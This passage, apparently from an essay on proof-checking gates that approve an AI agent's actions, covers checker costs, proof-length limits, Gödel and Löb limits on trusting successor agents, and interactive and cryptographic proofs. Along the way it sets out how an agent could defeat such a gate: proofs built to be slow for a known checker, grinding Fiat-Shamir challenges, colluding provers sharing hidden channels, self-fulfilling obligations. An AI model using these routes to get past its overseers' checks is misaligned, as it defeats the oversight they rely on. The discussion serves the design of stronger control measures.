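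The Lean Kernel Arena, a public benchmark, shows how much the cost varies in practice. It runs 36 Lean checkers, counting variants of the same program, on the same exported proofs. It also tests whether they reject invalid ones. To make results comparable across machines, it counts the instructions each checker executes and converts them to time at six billion per second. These were some of its figures on 28 November 2026:

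| Export | Size | Official checker | Fastest checker | Official checker's time per megabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library | 5.9 GB | 33.7 minutes | 63.0 seconds | 0.34 seconds |
| navier-stokes-euler | 1.5 GB | 11.2 minutes | about 16 seconds | 0.45 seconds |
| proj-applied-struct, a performance test | 110.6 KB | 14.0 seconds | about 1.2 milliseconds | 127 seconds |

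Size predicts the official checker's time fairly well for the two large collections of mathematics, but the small performance test takes about 370 times as long per megabyte as Mathlib. A gate that limited only the size of proofs could therefore admit far more checking work than intended.

The checker nano-lean is the fastest in all three rows, and on the small test it is more than 11,000 times as fast as the official one. Many tests in this group have names such as "discarded-argument" and "short-circuit-and", which suggests they involve work a well-designed checker can skip. But no checker finds every shortcut. On a similar test, unfold-before-literal, nano-lean takes about 2.6 seconds, while another checker, gruszka, takes 5 milliseconds. An agent that knows which checker the gate uses can look for proofs that this checker handles worst.

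Checkers have become much faster within a year. In January 2026, Hanson asked in Breitner's thread why a checker called nanoda was almost twice as fast as the official one on Mathlib. Its author, Chris Bailey, answered that it "only has to do this one thing" and can use simpler data structures. By late November, nano-lean was 32 times as fast as the official checker. This speed may make checkers more complicated. Breitner wrote a deliberately naive checker that covers only part of Lean, and it can't check all of Mathlib. Faster checkers need caches and shortcuts, which add code that people have to trust. One of the flaws that developers fixed in Lean 4.33.1 was in a cache of earlier comparisons.

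### A proof that cost as much to check as to find

Even with a suitable proof format and no adversary, checking can take a lot of computation. In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) settled whether the whole numbers from 1 to n can be coloured red and blue so that no triple satisfying a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, is all one colour. They found that this is possible for n up to 7,824 and impossible from 7,825 on.

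A computer can check in about a second that a two-colouring of the first 7,824 positive integers leaves no Pythagorean triple all one colour. The Π₁ half of the problem is the claim that all 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings of the first 7,825 fail this test. Heule and colleagues divided the colourings into a million cases and had a solver show that each case contained no valid colouring, recording its deductions as it went. The records came to almost 200 terabytes.

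Dividing the problem took 21,900 hours of processor time, solving the cases took 13,200, and checking the records took about 16,000. Checking therefore took nearly half as much processor time as the whole search, and more than solving alone. An average case took 47.5 seconds to solve and 60.6 to check. The team ran the search on 800 processors at once and finished it in about two days.

Checking took so long because the records listed each new deduction but not the earlier ones it followed from, so the checker had to find those itself. To test a deduction, it assumed the opposite and followed the forced consequences until it reached a contradiction. This repeated part of the solver's work.

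A prover can save the checker this effort by writing more down. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp, 2016) describes a format in which each deduction comes with the earlier ones it needs, in the order of use. A working checker for it fits in 25 lines of Python. A faster version in C checked 280 proofs from solver competitions in 14 minutes, while a leading checker for the older format needed more than a day. Working out the order still takes effort, which a gate can leave to the agent. In these experiments, a modified copy of the older checker did that work beforehand.

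Cruz-Filipe and colleagues also wrote a checker for their format in the proof assistant Coq, proved it correct, and ran it on the triples proof. Regenerating the records took 508 days of processor time. Converting them to the new format took 871 days and increased the files from 175 to 389 terabytes. Checking them took 2,608 days (about 62,600 hours), nearly twice as long as the original search of 35,000 hours, although the machines were different. The Coq checker was much slower than the C version, but people have more reason to trust it because it was proved correct. Whoever builds a gate may face the same choice between speed and trust.

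The time needed to search for a proof also depends on the prover's skill. Heule and colleagues estimated that their first method would take 300,000 hours, and better rules for dividing the problem into cases cut this to 35,000. Better provers find proofs faster, but checking speeds up only if they also find shorter proofs or write them in a format that is easier to check. Checking could therefore come to take up most of the total time.

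### How large AI-written proofs have become

The triples proof is mostly a huge list of cases. Proofs that rely on general theorems tend to be far shorter for what they establish, but AI systems now write very long ones. In August 2026, an Anthropic model wrote the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. It contains 29,511 theorems and 13 million lines of Lean, or about 10.5 million without generated boilerplate (Anthropic, 2026). According to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University lab whose members helped build the project's platform, the proof is more than five times the size of Mathlib.

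Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who was leading a five-year project to formalize the theorem, confirmed that the proof passes Lean's check. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he reports that compiling it on a machine with 96 processor cores took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib. Compiling includes much more than the kernel's check, since Lean first translates the source code into detailed proofs. If the kernel's checking time grew in the same proportion, checking the exported proof would take the official checker about 11 hours of processor time, and nano-lean about 21 minutes. Even if this extrapolation is several times too low, checking took far less computation than 11 days of work by a group of AI agents.

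The agents split the proof into many small files, which may also help with checking because small files are easier to spread over many machines. Ullrich (2026), one of Lean's main developers, counted 60,475 files in addition to the 8,312 from Mathlib. The median file has 63 lines, compared with 186 in Mathlib, probably because the platform gives each interesting theorem its own file and separates statements from proofs.

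The Arena's navier-stokes-euler export may be another large proof of this kind. Its name matches a set of papers on the equations of fluid flow that Computational Complexity discussed in September 2026 in connection with Lean. The official checker takes about 30 per cent longer per megabyte on this export than on Mathlib.

So ordinary computers could easily check the large mathematical proofs of 2026. But the provers wanted the checkers to succeed and had no reason to make the proofs slow to check. People designing a gate can't assume the same about the AI whose proofs it checks.

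### Limits on size and time

A gate can control the cost by refusing any proof that exceeds a fixed size or takes more than a fixed number of steps to check. Let L be the largest size it accepts and T the largest number of steps. In the notation of acceptance sets, the gate then accepts only

Acc(C, L, T) = {(s, p) in Acc(C) : |p| ≤ L, and C accepts (s, p) within T steps}.

The gate's design limits each proof check to at most T steps, however powerful the agent is.

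The total processor time still depends on how many proofs arrive. Suppose the gate allows 60 billion instructions per proof, which is 10 seconds at the Arena's rate. If it also accepts at most 1,000 submissions a day, checking takes at most 2.8 hours of processor time a day. Without a daily limit, an agent that produced a million worthless proofs a day could keep more than a hundred processors busy. The gate also needs a limit on the size of the proposed action, because it has to write the obligation before it can check anything.

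It makes sense to count instructions rather than seconds, because a busy computer takes longer to check the same proof. With a time limit, the gate might accept a proof one day and refuse it the next, and an agent that could slow the computer down could influence the result.

These limits can't let through a false statement that the unlimited checker would reject, because every pair in Acc(C, L, T) is also in Acc(C). If the checker is sound, an owner who finds the limits too strict can raise them, and the only downside is more computing time. If the checker has bugs, low limits can help, because some bugs appear only on huge inputs. The Lean developers give this as a second reason for their cap on numbers, since it keeps the kernel's arithmetic in a range where the underlying software has been well used. The same release fixed a memory error that an attacker could exploit only on a machine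 with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory.

The drawback is that the gate turns down some safe actions, and which ones depends partly on the checker. Under the 10-second limit, the official Lean checker would refuse proj-applied-struct, a valid proof that nano-lean accepts in about a millisecond. The Arena has its own time limits, and the official checker exceeds them on two exports of 24 and 32 kilobytes that nano-lean accepts. The Arena allows either answer in these two corner cases, but they show how a time limit can make one checker refuse what another accepts.

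A faster checker or a more skilful agent can recover some of these actions. The agent might find a shorter proof, or divide the action into smaller ones and prove each safe. The gate might also keep a library of theorems it has already checked, so that new proofs can cite them without proving them again. None of this helps when even the shortest proof is longer than L.

Such cases will exist whatever limit the owner picks. If someone could calculate, from a program's length, a size within which a proof of its safety must appear if it has one, a computer could try every string up to that size and find out whether the program has a proof. But no program can determine this for every program. So the shortest safety proofs must sometimes be longer than any such calculation predicts, even for fairly short programs.

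The owner can't always identify these actions either. When the gate rejects a safe action's proof because it is too long, the owner can't tell from the rejection whether the agent missed a shorter proof or none exists.

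## What a checker with fixed axioms cannot accept

Raising a checker's limits lets it accept longer proofs, but it still can't accept a statement that its axioms don't prove. More computing power lets an agent search more of the proofs the checker would accept, but an agent that reasons from stronger axioms than the checker's may be able to prove that an action is safe even when the checker would accept no proof of it.

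Suppose the checker uses Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. The agent proposes to run a program that goes through every PA proof in order of length. If the program finds a proof of 0 = 1, it pays out 400, which takes the balance below 300. Otherwise it never touches the account. The program is safe exactly when PA is *consistent*, meaning it proves no contradiction. Almost all mathematicians believe it is. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory with enough arithmetic proves its own consistency, so the gate will refuse this program however long the agent searches for a proof of safety. If the owner adds "PA is consistent" to the axioms, that proof takes a few lines.

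### Short statements with long proofs

Stronger axioms can also shorten the proofs of statements that weaker ones can prove. Gödel was the first to study the lengths of proofs, in a short 1936 paper that contains the *speed-up theorem* (Buss, 2021, *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*). In its modern form, the theorem concerns a consistent theory S with enough arithmetic, and a theory T formed by adding to S an axiom that S cannot prove. For every computable function f, however fast it grows, some statement provable in both theories has a T-proof of some length ℓ but no S-proof shorter than f(ℓ).

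Here is an example:

"This statement has no proof in PA with fewer than a googolplex symbols."

Peano arithmetic (PA) can express the statement "This statement has no proof in PA shorter than a googolplex symbols", where a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. If a shorter proof existed, PA could also prove that it exists, which would refute the statement and make PA inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, the statement is true. PA can prove it by checking every shorter string, but no computer could store that proof. If we add the axiom that PA is consistent, the argument above becomes a short formal proof.

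Gödel's own claim was about the step from arithmetic about numbers to arithmetic about sets of numbers, and each further step of that kind. He didn't publish a proof. Buss gave the first publicly known proof 58 years later, in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (1994).

The same effect appears in a limited version of the program that searches for contradictions, which stops after checking all proofs of at most n symbols. Its safety depends on a *finite consistency statement*, Con_T(n), the statement that no T-proof of length n or less ends in a contradiction. The theory T can prove this for any particular n, since only finitely many strings need checking. Harvey Friedman showed in 1979 that the proof must have at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε greater than 0, and asked whether a polynomial number is enough. It is enough for PA, standard set theory and many other theories, as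 Pudlák (2016) reviews in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*. Such a proof is far shorter than one that goes through all the strings, because their number grows exponentially with n.

These proofs are still very long compared with the statements they prove. Writing n in binary takes only about log n digits, so the lower bound is exponential in the length of the statement, as *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) notes. If n is 10³⁰, it fits in 100 binary digits, but if ε were one half, the proof would need at least 10¹⁵ symbols, about a petabyte. In a theory that proves T consistent, substituting n into the general statement gives a proof of roughly log n symbols.

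Friedman's lower bound comes from a bounded version of Gödel's argument. Let δ(n) be a sentence equivalent to "δ(n) has no T-proof of length n or less". If T is consistent, δ(n) is true and every T-proof of it is longer than n. A short argument leads from Con_T(n) to δ(n), so a very short T-proof of Con_T(n) would give a T-proof of δ(n) of length n or less, which is impossible.

### Chaitin's theorem and complex actions

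Gregory Chaitin found a different kind of unprovable statement in the 1970s. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are too few short programs to go around. There are fewer than 2ⁿ programs shorter than n bits, so fewer than one in a thousand strings of n + 10 bits have complexity below n.

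Chaitin's incompleteness theorem states that for every sound theory T, meaning one that proves only true statements, there is a number c such that T proves no statement of the form K(x) > n with n above c. To see why, suppose a program searches T's proofs until it finds one of K(x) > 6,000 for some x, then prints that x. The search code might take 5,000 bits and the number 6,000 another 13. If the search succeeded, a program of about 5,013 bits would print a string that no program of 6,000 bits or fewer can print. So T has no such proof, although K(x) > 6,000 is true of almost every long string.

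Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, applies this to AI. Hasan encodes a system's input, its output and the policy it must follow as one string x, and writes P(x) for the claim that the output complies. The theorem is that for large enough n, a sound theory proves no statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n.

Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above any given complexity, and describes this as a fundamental limit on verifying AI safety that holds regardless of computing resources.

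The theorem is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Whatever P is, a proof of "P(x) and K(x) > n" contains a proof of K(x) > n, which Chaitin's theorem rules out. A gate needs a proof of P(x) alone. Suppose the agent pays 120 from the account and attaches a memo of a million random digits. The complete record has very high complexity, yet one subtraction shows that the payment is safe. The same subtraction works for every memo, so the gate can certify compliant records of any complexity. These records are also numerous enough to satisfy Hasan's "richness" assumption, that compliant strings make up at least a fixed fraction of all strings at infinitely many lengths.

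More generally, if a program can always decide whether a given record complies, then any theory with basic arithmetic proves every true P(x), because the program's run can be written out as a proof. Hasan's examples include collision avoidance and minimum stopping distances for a single decision, which a program could decide once the rules are exact. Hasan's remedy of attaching a proof of compliance to each case is also hard to reconcile with the conclusion, because it wouldn't work for a case that had no proof.

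The threshold c limits proofs about complexity, which few owners will need. An owner worried about hidden messages might want a proof that an agent's random-looking data has no shorter description. If the specification demanded one, the gate would have to reject every long file, including the truly random ones. Requiring a proof of low complexity avoids this problem, because an agent can supply a short program that prints the file.

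The axioms of existing proof assistants are easily strong enough for most ordinary safety claims. Lean's axioms are stronger than those of standard set theory, which cover nearly all published mathematics. Kang and Kim mention that engineers have used invariants to prove an operating-system kernel and a compiler correct. They advise building a system so that its safety is proved before deployment, since a proof may not exist for a system that was built first and verified later. The program that searches for contradictions is a contrived exception. But an agent may have a practical reason to propose installing another agent that relies on proofs, and the safety of that action depends on what a theory proves.

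### Löb's theorem

Write □φ for "T proves φ". It would be convenient if T could prove □φ → φ for every φ, meaning that whatever T proves is true. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it can't do this in general:

if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

A theory can therefore vouch for its proofs of a statement only if it already proves that statement. The argument uses three facts about theories with enough arithmetic. If T proves a statement, T also proves that it does. T proves that its theorems are closed under ordinary inference. And T proves □φ → □□φ. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, sets out a twelve-line derivation, which shortens to this:

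1. Assume that T proves □φ → φ.
2. By Gödel's method for constructing self-referential sentences, there is a ψ such that T proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ).
3. From left to right, this gives □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
4. Since □ψ → □□ψ, it follows that □ψ → □φ.
5. Together with line 1, this gives □ψ → φ.
6. Line 5 is the right-hand side of line 2, so T proves ψ, and therefore also □ψ.
7. Lines 5 and 6 give φ.

If φ is 0 = 1, then □φ → φ amounts to the claim that T is consistent, and Löb's theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

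Ahrenbach points out that philosophers' usual logics of knowledge take "whatever someone knows is true" as an axiom, and become inconsistent when the knower can form sentences like ψ. He proposes weaker axioms for knowledge and belief. Weakening the axioms doesn't help a proof checker, because the three facts about □ are theorems about what T can prove, so nobody can drop them.

### Approving a successor

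Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), studied what this means for an AI that improves itself. Their 2013 paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, models agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which then do the same, like tiles repeating across a floor.

Suppose agent A manages the account and wants to hand it over to a more capable agent, B. Both use theory T and act only on proofs. Let safe(m) be the statement that a payment of m leaves at least 300.

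1. A may install B only if T proves that every payment B makes will be safe.
2. A can read B's code, so T proves that if B pays m, then □safe(m).
3. A can't predict B's payments, because B will know more and find proofs that A can't. So A needs T to prove □safe(m) → safe(m) for every m, including 400.
4. T proves that safe(400) is false. Together with line 3, T would then prove that safe(400) has no proof.
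5. An inconsistent theory proves everything. So if T proves that even one statement has no proof, T proves its own consistency, and Gödel's theorem rules that out if T is consistent.

This is the *Löbian obstacle*. B is as careful as A and follows the same rule, but A can't approve B on that basis. People sometimes take the problem to be only that some safe successors have no proof of safety. That would be less serious, because an agent could choose other successors.

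Line 3 matters because a useful successor will do things its predecessor couldn't have worked out. MIRI calls reasoning about such a successor *Vingean reflection*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how an agent can reason reliably about its later versions.

The obstacle arises when A has to rely on B's proofs being correct. A can fully certify a successor whose code does the subtraction itself and rejects any payment above 195, because T can prove directly that this code never makes an unsafe payment. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the obstacle as ruling out full certification of a successor, which is too broad, and proposes approximate trust over a limited period instead.

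Limiting the length of B's proofs helps only partly. If B may use proofs of at most n symbols, T can prove that none of them shows safe(400), because such a proof would lead to a proof of a contradiction only slightly longer than n. A's approval then needs a proof of at least about n^ε symbols, by Friedman's bound. A single argument covering every n would avoid these long proofs, but a bounded form of Löb's theorem limits such an argument. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states the theorem, following work by Andrew Critch. If T proves that, for all large k, a proof of φ(k) of length at most k would make φ(k) true, then such a proof exists for all large enough k.

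The same paper uses this theorem to show that two copies of a program can cooperate when each searches for a proof that the other will. Each finds one if its search limit is large enough, because the claim is self-fulfilling. The owner of a gate should therefore avoid obligations that refer to what the gate itself will accept, since an agent might be able to prove them without showing anything about safety.

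### Ways round the obstacle

One solution is a descending chain of theories, where each Tₙ₊₁ is Tₙ plus the assumption that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈. But each successor has weaker axioms than its predecessor, even if it is cleverer, and after ten replacements the agent uses T₀, the weakest theory in the chain, and can't approve another successor this way. Starting with a higher theory allows more replacements, but the first agent then has to rely on more assumptions.

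*Parametric polymorphism* avoids running out by leaving the position in the chain unspecified. In one version, T has a symbol κ that stands for some whole number, and this extra axiom for every formula φ:

if κ > 0 and T proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

Each agent now must prove that nothing will go wrong in the next κ steps. If B has proved this when it takes over, A can conclude that nothing will go wrong for κ − 1 steps after the handover. A checks the first step itself, which makes κ steps in total. So A can approve B even though both use the same theory, and B can approve another successor in the same way.

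The axioms are sound whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms are trivially true. If all the axioms hold when κ is n, then everything T proves also holds for that value, which is what the new axioms require when κ is n + 1. In the LessWrong discussion *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, one participant argues that a later agent will never discover that κ is too small, because it never discovers anything about κ, and that it can always tile.

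The drawback is that agents must state their goals as countdowns, such as "safe for κ steps". People looking at the theory from outside can see that this holds for every κ and conclude that the account is safe forever. The agents can't draw that conclusion in T, which can't even prove that κ is greater than 0.

Other approaches give up certainty. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI introduced *logical induction*, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. A logical inductor comes to give a probability near 1 to the consistency of its theory up to any particular proof length, and in a certain sense it comes to treat its own later probabilities as reliable. But these guarantees hold in the long run, with no useful bound on the error at a given time, and the known algorithm is much too slow to use. A gate of the kind described here also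 couldn't accept a high probability in place of a proof.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning. It studies agents that maximise expected utility, and defines one agent as trusting another if the first doesn't prefer to modify the second. The first result is that an agent that chooses its entire policy at the start never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that only its outward behaviour affects how well it does. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because such an agent never has to trust a later decision it couldn't predict. Their next result lets the agent decide one situation at a time, but assumes that its separate decisions never get stuck in a pattern that is worse overall. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable", and go on to look for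 weaker ones. Even a complete theory of this kind would show only that an agent doesn't want to change its successor, not that the successor is safe.

### Does a gate avoid the obstacle?

A gate that checks every action doesn't need a theorem about the agent, such as a proof in T that all of the agent's proofs are correct. If the owner replaces A with a more capable B, the owner doesn't need A's approval, and the gate treats B's proofs exactly as it treated A's. When B asks to pay 120, the gate writes the obligation for that payment and checks B's proof of it.

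This works only if B's actions also go through the gate. Suppose A proposes to give a helper its own password to the account. A's proof would then have to cover everything the helper might ever do, and if the helper chooses its payments by finding proofs, the Löbian obstacle applies again. If the helper has no password and must submit each payment to the gate, A doesn't have to prove anything about it in advance.

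The owner still has to believe what T proves. When T proves that no violation ever occurs, it is enough that T is consistent and contains basic arithmetic. By Kang and Kim's argument, if that statement were false, T could also prove that a violation occurs by simple arithmetic, for example from a list of 17 payments and fees that leaves 299. T would then contradict itself.

A theory's consistency doesn't guarantee that every kind of statement it proves is true. If PA is consistent, then adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" produces another consistent theory, since otherwise PA would prove its own consistency, which a consistent PA cannot do. Yet the new theory proves that a program searching for a contradiction in PA will eventually find one, which it never will. An owner who wants a proof that a bill will *eventually* be paid therefore needs to trust more than the theory's consistency.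 Consistency is enough if the claim includes a deadline, such as "The program pays the bill within a thousand steps", because a finite calculation can refute the claim if it is false.

A stronger theory can prove T consistent, but then someone has to trust the stronger theory, and so on. Pudlák remarks that a theory's failure to prove its own consistency isn't important in itself, because a consistency proof is useless unless people already trust the theory used to prove it. An inconsistent theory would also prove itself consistent. Evidence of consistency has to come from outside the theory, for instance from people's understanding of what the axioms mean and their long failure to find a contradiction. Such evidence can mislead. Gottlob Frege published his axioms for arithmetic in 1893, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that they led to a contradiction. PA and standard set theory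 have survived much longer and much closer study.

When an agent proposes to replace the checker with a faster one, the gate can require a proof in T that whenever the new checker accepts a proof of a statement, T proves that statement too. This is a claim about two formal systems, and T can establish it without having to prove □φ → φ. The Löbian obstacle would prevent T from proving the stronger claim that everything the new checker accepts is true, assuming that the new checker accepts every proof in T. Once the weaker claim is proved, an owner who trusts T has the same reason to trust the new checker's answers. The condition allows faster checkers but no stronger axioms. If an agent asks for a new axiom because it can't prove some action safe, people have to judge whether to trust that axiom, and they should take into account that the agent asked for it.

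## Interactive and cryptographic proofs

A checker of formal proofs reads every line, so it can't check a proof that is too long for it to read. A verifier that asks the prover random questions can read much less, but it has a small probability of accepting a false claim. In some of these methods, that probability has a fixed upper limit however powerful the prover is, while in others, including the most widely used, it depends on what the prover can compute.

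### Checking by asking questions

The certificates that define NP are like a book, in the comparison that *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) draws: a reader can check the text but can't question it. In 1985, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff described a kind of proof that allows questions. In an *interactive proof*, the prover and the verifier exchange messages, and the verifier chooses some of its messages at random. The verifier must run in polynomial time. An interactive proof for a set L of true statements has two properties:

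- Completeness: if x is in L, an honest prover gets the verifier to accept x with high probability, often with certainty.
- Soundness: if x is not in L, the verifier accepts x with probability at most s, whatever the prover does.

The second condition applies even to provers that have unlimited computing power and know the verifier's full program. The limit s can be as large as one half, because repeating the protocol reduces it quickly. A cheating prover with a 50% chance of passing one run has about one chance in 10¹⁸ of passing all 60 runs if the protocol is repeated 60 times.

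### The sumcheck protocol

The *sumcheck protocol* lets a verifier check the sum of a polynomial over a huge number of inputs by asking random questions and evaluating the polynomial only once.

Suppose a payment system has three switches, x, y and z, and breaks a rule exactly when x and y are on and z is off. If we write 1 for on and 0 for off, the polynomial

g(x, y, z) = x · y · (1 − z)

equals 1 for a setting that breaks the rule and 0 for every other setting. The sum of g over all eight settings therefore counts the violations, and here it is 1. Anyone can check eight settings by hand, but n switches have 2ⁿ.

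The protocol uses a *finite field*, a number system in which arithmetic wraps round, here at the prime 101, so 102 counts as 1. An honest prover shows that the sum is 1 as follows.

1. The prover leaves x open, adds up g over the settings of y and z, and sends the result, g₁(X) = X. The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = 1, then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5. Since g₁(5) = 5, the prover must now show that the sum with x = 5 is 5.
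2. The prover sends g₂(Y) = 5Y. The verifier checks that g₂(0) + g₂(1) = 5 and picks 7, so the next sum must be 35.
3. The prover sends g₃(Z) = 35(1 − Z). The verifier checks that g₃(0) + g₃(1) = 35 and picks 10. The value there is −315, which is 89 in this field.
4. The verifier works out g(5, 7, 10) for itself, also gets 89, and accepts.

Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the sum is 0, meaning that no setting breaks the rule. The true polynomial g₁(X) = X would fail the first test, because 0 + 1 isn't 0. The prover can instead send h(X) = 1 − 2X, which passes because h(0) + h(1) = 1 − 1 = 0. But h and g₁ agree only at 34. If the verifier happens to pick 34, the remaining claim is true and the prover can finish honestly. If it picks any other number, the prover has another false claim to defend in the next round. If the prover never gets a lucky pick in any round, the verifier catches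 the false claim with its own calculation at the end.

Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points. A cheat therefore gets lucky in any one round with probability at most d/|F|, where |F| is the number of elements in the field. Over n rounds, the probability of accepting a false sum is at most

nd/|F|.

In the example this is 3/101, or about 3 per cent. With 20 variables, degree 3 in each variable and a field of about 2⁶¹ elements, it is 60/2⁶¹, or about 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁷. The verifier reads 20 polynomials with four coefficients each, while the prover has to sum over more than a million settings. The field also has to be larger than the number of settings, because in a field of 101 elements, 101 violations would count as none.

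This bound holds regardless of the prover's computing power or intelligence because it follows from how often two different polynomials can agree. An agent that keeps trying gets more chances, but at a million false claims a day, it would need about 100 million years on average to get one accepted.

The bound assumes that the prover can't predict the verifier's random numbers. A prover that knew the verifier would pick 34 could cheat every time. A gate that uses sumcheck therefore needs a source of randomness that the agent can neither predict nor influence, and this source becomes part of the trusted base. Like any checker, the verifier's program can also contain bugs. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) addresses errors in the protocol's design by formalizing it in the proof assistant Isabelle, but a gate would still need a correct implementation.

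### What a fast verifier can check

Sumcheck is the main ingredient in a theorem that Adi Shamir published in 1992:

IP = PSPACE.

IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, as *State of the Art Report* (2023) reviews. The two classes are equal, and they include the problem of recognising tautologies. If NP ≠ coNP, every proof system has some tautologies with no short written proof, but a prover can convince a fast verifier of any tautology by answering its questions.

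The theorem puts no limit on the honest prover's work, and in Shamir's protocol this work can take exponential time. An agent that had to sum over 2³⁰⁰ settings could never answer the first question.

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017), in *Delegating Computation*, the full version of a 2008 paper, asked what an ordinary computer could prove. They had in mind projects in which volunteers lend their computers to search radio recordings for signals from space. A dishonest volunteer could report that a recording contains nothing, and the organisers want to check this without repeating the search. The protocol treats the computation as a circuit with S gates arranged in d layers, and an input of n bits. The costs are:

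| | Growth |
|---|---|
| Prover's time | polynomial in S |
| Verifier's time | n times a polynomial in d and log S |
| Messages exchanged | d times a polynomial in log S |

The verifier starts from the claimed output and uses sumcheck to turn a claim about each layer into a claim about the layer below, until it reaches a claim about the input, which it can check directly. For a circuit with a trillion gates in a thousand layers, the verifier's work depends on the number of layers and the number of binary digits in a trillion, which is 40, rather than on the number of gates. Soundness again holds however powerful the prover is.

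The method works best when many steps of a computation can run at once. If every step depends on the one before, the circuit has about as many layers as gates, and the verifier saves no time. The circuit also needs a short description. Without one, the verifier has to process the circuit beforehand, which takes about as long as running it, and can use the result only once.

### Reading a few bits of a proof

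The prover can also write the proof in a form that spreads any mistake across the whole text. The *PCP theorem* (for "probabilistically checkable proof"), from the 1990s, states that this is possible for every problem in NP. A program can rewrite any certificate so that a verifier who reads only three randomly chosen bits has a fixed chance of catching a false claim, however long the proof is. Even if one check missed a false proof 90 per cent of the time, the probability that 400 independent checks would all miss it is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹. Those checks read at most 1,200 bits in total.

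However, the prover must not change the text once the questions begin. Otherwise it could make up each bit after learning which ones the verifier wants. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the verifier needs either the entire text or some guarantee that it stays fixed, which is hard to get over a network.

One remedy is to question two provers separately. They may agree on a strategy beforehand but can't communicate during the questioning. According to *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023), a verifier can then check any computation of T steps in time that grows only with a power of log T, plus roughly the time needed to read the input. If the provers were AI agents, their owner would have to be sure they had no hidden way to communicate, and a more capable pair may be better at finding one.

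### Proofs that depend on the prover's limits

In 1992, Joe Kilian found a more efficient way to keep a prover from changing its proof during questioning. It uses a *hash function*, which turns a string of any length into a short fingerprint. The prover writes the long PCP string, sends the verifier its fingerprint, and only then learns which bits to reveal. With each bit, the prover sends a little extra data that ties the bit to the fingerprint. To change its answers, the prover would need two different strings with the same fingerprint.

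Some different texts must share a fingerprint, because there are far more possible texts than fingerprints. The method's security depends on the assumption that nobody can find such a pair, so cryptographers call the method an *argument* rather than a proof. *Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?* (2019) defines the two almost identically, except that a proof must be sound against every prover (*unconditional* soundness), while an argument must be sound only against provers that run in polynomial time (*computational* soundness).

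The verifier of an argument can have many false claims in its acceptance set Acc(C), and the owner relies on no agent being powerful enough to find their proofs. False claims in Acc(C) would count as a bug in a formal proof checker, but arguments allow them by design.

Accepting this risk allows very short proofs. A *SNARK*, or succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge, is a single message that can be far smaller than the ordinary certificate. Companies such as those behind the Ethereum blockchain already use such systems. They could also help a gate with long formal proofs that it would otherwise refuse. The agent could run the checker on a terabyte of proof and send a short argument that there is a proof the checker accepts. The gate would not have to read the proof, but any bug in the checker would remain, because the argument shows only that the checker accepts something.

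Finding two texts with the same 256-bit fingerprint by trial and error takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts. At 10¹⁸ attempts a second, this would take about ten trillion years, and lengthening the fingerprint increases the work of cheating much faster than the work of honest use. So a faster agent isn't much of a threat unless it also discovers a better method. People trust cryptographic assumptions because experts have tried to break them and failed, but most experts also believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis until AI systems refuted it. That refutation doesn't break hash functions, but it weakens the argument that a problem must be hard because people haven't solved it.

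### Replacing the verifier's random questions

Many SNARKs start as interactive protocols. In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published a way to remove the interaction. The prover hashes the conversation so far and uses the result in place of the verifier's next random number. Anyone can later recompute the hashes and check the transcript.

This lets a strong prover search for a false proof that passes. In the sumcheck example, a dishonest prover had to send its false polynomial and hope for a lucky number. Now it can compute the number itself and, if the number is unlucky, change the polynomial slightly and try again. With degree 3 and a field of 2⁶¹ elements, it needs about 8 × 10¹⁷ attempts, which takes nine days at a trillion hashes a second. During live questioning, the gate could shut the agent out after its first failed attempt. Here the gate receives only the attempt that worked. Designers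 can deal with this particular attack by using a larger field. With 2¹²⁸ elements, the search would take more than 10¹⁸ years at the same rate.

A deeper problem is that the usual security argument treats the hash function as completely random, although a real hash function is a fixed, public program. Researchers had long known of protocols that are secure with a random function and insecure with any real one, but these protocols were artificial. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) describes an attack on a standard protocol based on the one by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. An attacker who can design the program a statement is about can produce an accepted proof of a false statement.

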